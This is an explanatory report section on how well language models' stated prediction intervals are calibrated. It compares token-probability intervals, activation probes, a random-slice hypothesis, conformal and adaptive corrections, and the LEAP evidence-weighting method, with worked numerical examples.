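Epstein and colleagues compared stated intervals with a model's own probabilities more directly. Their test, FermiEval, uses estimation problems from the Science Olympiad, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. Each answer is the exponent of a power of ten, so the answer to the penny question is 13, for 10¹³. They used 500 questions to tune their methods and another 500 to test them. The main models, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a Grok model, were small and are now old. The models' 99% intervals contained the answer about 65% of the time on average, and coverage hardly changed between stated levels of 90% and 99.8%.

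Each answer is a whole number, so it usually fits into one token, and the researchers could read GPT-4o-mini's probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens. Starting with the most likely number, they added up the probabilities until the total passed the stated level, then took the lowest and highest of the included numbers as the interval. For example, if the model gives 6 a probability of 50%, 7 a probability of 30% and 5 a probability of 12%, the 90% interval runs from 5 to 7.

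| Stated level | Coverage, stated interval | Coverage, token probabilities | Interval score, stated interval | Interval score, token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% | 27.9 | 33.3 |
| 95% | 59% | 89% | 55.6 | 52.7 |
| 99% | 64% | 90% | 237.6 | 191.0 |

Using token probabilities raised coverage by 22 to 30 points, but at the 90% level it made the interval score worse. One possible reason is that the most probable numbers can have gaps between them. If 5, 6 and 7 hold 88% of the probability and the next most likely number is 20, a 90% interval has to run from 5 to 20.

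The tuning may also have contributed. Epstein and colleagues used a single setting to flatten or sharpen the probabilities, and chose it to minimise the average score over all stated levels. With token probabilities, scores at 99% are almost six times as large as at 90%, so they dominate the average. The best setting for 99% may therefore give poor intervals at 90%.

The higher coverage suggests that GPT-4o-mini's answers were more uncertain than its stated intervals implied, but some of the extra spread may come from the tuning. The two methods also differ because the model could reason briefly before stating an interval, whereas the token probabilities describe an immediate answer.

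### Percentiles from a model's internal activity

A forecast such as 127.4 takes several tokens, so the probabilities of the first token don't give the distribution of the whole number. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) tried to recover the percentiles of a model's forecast before the model writes anything. They gave Llama-2-7B about 66,000 artificial series of numbers and had it continue each one 100 times. They trained small networks, called probes, to predict the percentiles of those 100 answers from the model's internal activity at the end of the series. For this training they used the pinball loss, with the model's own answers in place of outcomes.

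The probes' 90% intervals contained between 90.5% and 91.3% of the model's answers. Coverage of a forecast normally means how often the intervals contain the true value, which these percentages do not measure. If Llama's answers lie between 110 and 130 and the outcome is 160, even a probe that predicts the answers perfectly gives an interval that misses the outcome. When Piskorz and colleagues compared central estimates with true values, the average squared error was 0.0562 for the probe and 0.0555 for Llama's own mean, so the probe was about as accurate as the model it was trained to imitate.

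The probes were less reliable on unfamiliar data. On real series from collections that a probe had trained on, its 90% intervals contained 88.5% of the model's answers. Coverage fell to 82.1% for collections left out of the training and to 67.7% for a probe trained only on artificial series. A researcher also needs access to the model's internal activity and must train a new probe for each model.

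However, probes have an advantage for studying ways of asking. They read the model's distribution before it writes its first number, so a lower bound can't influence an upper one. A researcher could compare the probe's p10 and p90 with the bounds the model states in each format to see which format's bounds are closest to the model's own distribution. If the model reasons before it answers, the researcher would also have to decide when to take the reading, because the distribution may change during the reasoning.

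### A random slice of the distribution

Epstein and colleagues suggest that intervals are narrow because a model infers a full distribution from its evidence, but each answer draws on only a slice of it, which the model treats as the whole. The slice holds a share β of the probability, and its position is random. This may happen because written reasoning follows a single path and the answer depends on that path, as when a model considers only the case in which a silver mine reopens.

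Let I be the probability that lies below the slice, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 − β. At stated level 1 − α, the model leaves out α/2 of the slice at each end. In the full distribution, therefore:

- the probability below the lower bound is I + βα/2;
- the probability below the upper bound is I + β(1 − α/2).

The difference between them is β(1 − α), wherever the slice lies. If the full distribution is correct, this is the expected coverage. With β = 0.65 and α = 0.1, it is 0.65 × 0.9 = 58.5%. (One line of the published proof has (1 − α)/β instead, which would be more than 100% in this case.)

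Suppose a model's full distribution for the silver deficit is normal, with a p10 of 90 and a p90 of 150. The correct 90% interval runs from 81 to 159. With β = 0.65, the model might give any of these instead:

| Slice behind the answer | Stated 90% interval | Probability inside |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest 65% | 77 to 127 | 58.5% |
| Middle 65% | 101 to 139 | 58.5% |
| Highest 65% | 113 to 163 | 58.5% |

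At stated levels of 90%, 95% and 99%, the hypothesis with β = 0.65 predicts coverage of 58.5%, 61.8% and 64.4%. GPT-4o-mini's actual coverage of 63%, 59% and 64% is close to this, but a model that ignores the stated level would also produce these figures.

Lower confidence levels are a better test. If the full distribution is correct, coverage can never exceed the stated level, because β is at most 1. But Bahaj and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini's 60% intervals contained 68.9% of the answers to general knowledge questions. Their prompt may have been faulty, or the full distribution may have been too wide for those questions, but random slices of a correct distribution can't explain the result.

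The hypothesis also implies that asking for each bound in a fresh context leaves expected coverage at 58.5%, though nobody seems to have tested this. The lower bound would come from one random slice and the upper bound from another. The probability between them would be β(1 − α) plus the difference between the two slices' positions, which averages zero. Coverage could still vary widely between individual intervals. A favorable pair of slices gives bounds of 77 and 163, which contain 93.5% of the probability, while the opposite pair gives 113 and 127, which contain only 23.5%.

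This assumes that the bounds can't cross, which is true if β is at least 1/(2 − α), or about 0.53 for 90% intervals. With smaller slices, some pairs cross and coverage rises slightly, because a crossed pair has 0% coverage rather than negative coverage. This is why coverage rose from 40% to 43% in the earlier mine example. The expected interval score still doesn't change, as long as crossed pairs stay in the data, because it is the sum of one term for each bound, and each bound on its own varies exactly as before.

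Under the hypothesis, fresh contexts help only if the question affects which slice the model uses. In the extreme case, a question about the lower bound would always bring up the lowest slice, and a question about the upper bound would always bring up the highest. A 90% interval would then have a coverage of 1 − αβ, or 93.5%. This is a mathematical version of the steered search proposed for people.

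Epstein and colleagues prove that, even if the slices are random, a researcher can recover the true p5 by collecting many 90% intervals and taking the 5th percentile of their lower bounds. With β = 0.65, the lower bounds are spread evenly, in terms of probability, between the 3.25th and 38.25th percentiles of the full distribution. Their 5th percentile is 5% of the way along that range, at 3.25 + 0.05 × 35 = 5. In general, its position is βα/2 + (α/2)(1 − β) = α/2, so the researcher doesn't need to know β. The 95th percentile of the upper bounds gives the true p95 in the same way.

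With only 19 intervals, the researcher can take the lowest lower bound and the highest upper bound and get an expected coverage of 90% for any β. The naive sampling model also requires 19 remembered cases for 90%, and each bound does become a single random draw as β approaches zero. The median lower bound and the median upper bound would still have a coverage of only 58.5%. If the hypothesis is right, merging intervals helps when the researcher keeps the outermost bounds, but not when she uses the medians.

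Epstein and colleagues report no test of this method, which depends on the answers varying widely. In the silver example, the lower bound should range from 77 to 113 between calls. If a model gives "101 to 139" nearly every time, its intervals must be narrow for some other reason, and the range between the outer percentiles will be just as narrow. GPT-OSS-120B's answers about stock returns, for example, hardly varied between runs. If the model's full distribution is wrong, the percentiles that the method recovers will also be wrong.

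### Conformal correction

Conformal correction uses outcomes, so it can also deal with a distribution that is wrong. The usual version has four steps:

1. Collect n past questions with known outcomes, and the intervals that the model gave for them.
2. For each question, measure how far the outcome fell outside the interval. If it fell inside, record its distance from the nearer bound as a negative number.
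3. Sort these errors from smallest to largest and pick the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
4. Move both bounds of every new interval outwards by that amount, or inwards if it is negative.

Suppose a model gave 80% intervals for nine past questions, with errors of −12, −9, −8, −5, −3, −1, 4, 10 and 25. The six negative errors are for intervals that contained the outcome. The correction uses the error at position 0.8 × (9 + 1) = 8 in this list, which is 10. Each bound of a new interval therefore moves outward by 10, so 90 to 150 becomes 80 to 160.

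This works because, if the new question is like the old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined order. In eight of those places it is no larger than 10, so the widened interval contains the outcome at least 80% of the time. This holds even if the model's original intervals are poor, though the correction is then larger.

In FermiEval, the correction brought coverage close to the stated level for all three main models. It also reduced their average interval score by 25% at the 90% level, 28% at 95% and 59% at 99%. For GPT-4o-mini, the corrected scores were 20.8, 42.7 and 109.0, which were better at every level than the scores obtained with token probabilities.

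Hobor and colleagues applied a different version of this correction to the models' 95% intervals for population statistics, which had contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time. They divided each estimate's error by the width of its interval and found the multiplier that would have covered enough past errors. The new interval extends from the estimate in each direction by the old width times this multiplier. Coverage came close to 95% for most combinations of model, reasoning effort and dataset.

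The multipliers were typically between 2 and 5. The formula applies the multiplier to the full width of the original interval on both sides, so the corrected intervals are four to ten times as wide as the originals. Hobor and colleagues incorrectly describe them as two to five times as wide.

The corrected interval is also always symmetric around the estimate, so it loses any information the model gave about which side was more uncertain. For example, if a model estimates a share of 18% with an interval of 15% to 21%, a multiplier of 4 gives −6% to 42%. An original interval of 17% to 23% would give the same result, because the formula uses only the interval's width.

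The correction also depends on the number of past questions. Hobor and colleagues computed it from 30 of the 100 questions in each dataset. For a 95% target, the formula then uses the largest of the 30 errors, so a single bad estimate can determine the width of every new interval. They recommend at least 15 past questions, but a 95% target needs at least 19. With only 15, the formula would require the 16th smallest error, which doesn't exist.

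### One adjustment or one for each end

FermiEval's correction moves both bounds by the same amount, which wastes width when the misses fall mostly on one side. Suppose a model gives 80% intervals of 90 to 150 for a group of similar questions, and 2% of outcomes fall below them and 30% above. If the outcomes follow a normal curve, it has a mean of about 138 and a standard deviation of about 23. With plenty of past questions, the two kinds of correction give these results:

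| Correction | Interval | Misses below | Misses above | Width | Expected interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 to 150 | 2% | 30% | 60 | 106 |
| Same amount at both ends | 82 to 158 | 0.8% | 19% | 76 | 101 |
| Separate amount for each end | 108 to 168 | 10% | 10% | 60 | 82 |

Both corrections reach 80% coverage. The shared correction lowers the lower bound, which was already too low, and outcomes still fall above the interval almost twice as often as they should. The separate correction raises both bounds by about 18, so the interval is no wider than before.

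Agrawal and O'Sullivan (2026) correct each bound separately in *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts*. They keep two lists of errors, one for how far the outcome was below the lower bound and the other for how far it was above the upper bound. They correct each bound by the error in position (1 − α/2)(n + 1) of its list, so that each side has a miss rate of α/2. Either correction can be negative, which moves that bound inwards, as happens to the lower bound in the table.

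Separate corrections need more data than a shared one because each end has a stricter target. At the 80% level, a shared correction needs at least four past questions and separate corrections need at least nine. At 90%, a shared correction needs at least nine and separate ones at least nineteen. Reliable estimates take many more. Neither Epstein and colleagues nor Hobor and colleagues corrected the two ends separately. Separate corrections should help most in cases like the measles forecasts, where outcomes fell above the range at least seven times as often as below it.

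### When past errors are a poor guide

The ranking argument assumes that past and new questions are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. If conditions change, the new question is no longer equally likely to take any place in the ranking. A correction based on a calm year for metal prices will be too small in a crisis, when large errors are more common.

If a language model learned the answers to the past questions in training, its errors on them will be smaller than its errors on new questions, and the correction will be too small. Past errors also become less relevant when the model version or the way of asking changes. A researcher who computes a correction for range answers and then switches to asking for each bound separately should compute it again.

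Agrawal and O'Sullivan show what changing conditions do in practice. They forecast hourly electricity prices in Great Britain in 2025 with a neural network trained on market data, not a language model. Its 80% intervals had coverage of 77.8%. A fixed correction based on errors from the second half of 2024 overshot, raising coverage to 84.8%. A correction recalculated every day from the latest 60 days brought it to 80.1%. For the 90% intervals, these were the misses at each end:

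| Correction | Misses below | Misses above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8% | 4.7% |
| Fixed | 3.9% | 4.9% |
| Recalculated daily | 4.8% | 5.2% |

The daily correction came close to the ideal of 5% on each side, but it did not improve the interval score at either level. It also did little for the hours that mattered most, the 52 when the price went above £200 per megawatt-hour. Coverage of the 90% intervals in those hours rose only from 11.5% to 19.2%. Any forecaster looks worse when judged on hours chosen by their outcome, but Agrawal and O'Sullivan achieved 65% coverage in the same hours by combining the network with two other models, one of which drew its percentiles directly from past prices. The combined intervals had almost the same average width. The conformal correction added the same amount to every hour, so it could not widen the intervals specifically when a price spike was likely.

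*Adaptive* conformal methods respond to each new outcome. Sanchela and Anand (2026), in *Local Matters*, describe the standard rule, which adjusts the miss rate that the correction aims for:

new aim = old aim + γ × (α − 1 after a miss, or α − 0 after a hit)

Suppose the target miss rate, α, is 10% and the step size, γ, is 0.05. After a miss, the miss rate used to set the next interval drops from 10% to 5.5%, so that interval is wider. A hit would instead raise it from 10% to 10.5%, making the next interval slightly narrower. Nine hits cancel out one miss, which pulls the long-run miss rate towards 10% however the data change.

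The guarantee becomes useful only after many outcomes. With these settings, the miss rate is guaranteed only to be within 19 percentage points of the target after 100 outcomes, and within 1.9 points after 1,000. These are worst cases, but they matter for language models' forecasts because some outcomes arrive slowly. An electricity market produces 24 outcomes a day, while the annual silver deficit produces one a year.

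Good coverage over a long period can also hide shorter periods of poor coverage. Sanchela and Anand describe a wind power forecast with 90.2% coverage overall but only 54.7% in selected 24-hour windows. They propose giving more weight to clustered misses, which improved coverage within short windows on nine sets of energy data.

### Setting the width from the evidence

Another approach lets the model judge the evidence but not set the width of the interval. *LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows a model one piece of evidence at a time and asks what value that evidence suggests for the quantity. Fixed rules then turn a description of the evidence into a standard deviation. For indirect evidence, the rules start at 18% of the quantity's scale. They multiply this by 0.85 if the evidence gives a single number, 0.95 if it comes from a second-tier source, 1.2 if it is weak, 1.15 if it is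 unreliable and 1.05 if it only partly matches the question. When all five apply, the result is 21%. For a suggested silver deficit of 140 and a scale of 140, the standard deviation is then about 30.

A formula combines these values with a starting distribution, which is based on historical data where possible. Each value gets a weight of 1 divided by its squared standard deviation, and the sum of the weights determines the width of the final distribution. The researcher reads p10 and p90 from that distribution. Because the model never states a bound, neither the format of the question nor the order of the bounds can affect p10 or p90.

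However, the final width depends only on the standard deviations and not on whether the pieces of evidence agree. Suppose the starting distribution has a mean of 120 and a standard deviation of 30, and two pieces of evidence, also with standard deviations of 30, suggest 70 and 170. The 80% interval runs from 98 to 142, which contains neither value and is the same interval as if both had suggested 120. The distribution is also always normal, so the upper bound can't be further from the median than the lower one.

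Chen and colleagues compared this method with giving a model all the same evidence at once and asking for a number with a range around it. With the method, a scaled version of the CRPS improved for all five models in the main test, falling from 0.541 to 0.020 for GPT-5.4-mini but only from 0.2594 to 0.2578 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Only 52 of the 347 tasks had numerical answers, and some of those were research questions, not forecasts. A better central estimate can improve the CRPS even if the widths are no better, so the improvement doesn't show that the fixed rules set the widths well. Chen and colleagues chose the rules' numbers in advance rather than fitting them to past errors, so the resulting 80% intervals are not guaranteed to contain 80% of outcomes.
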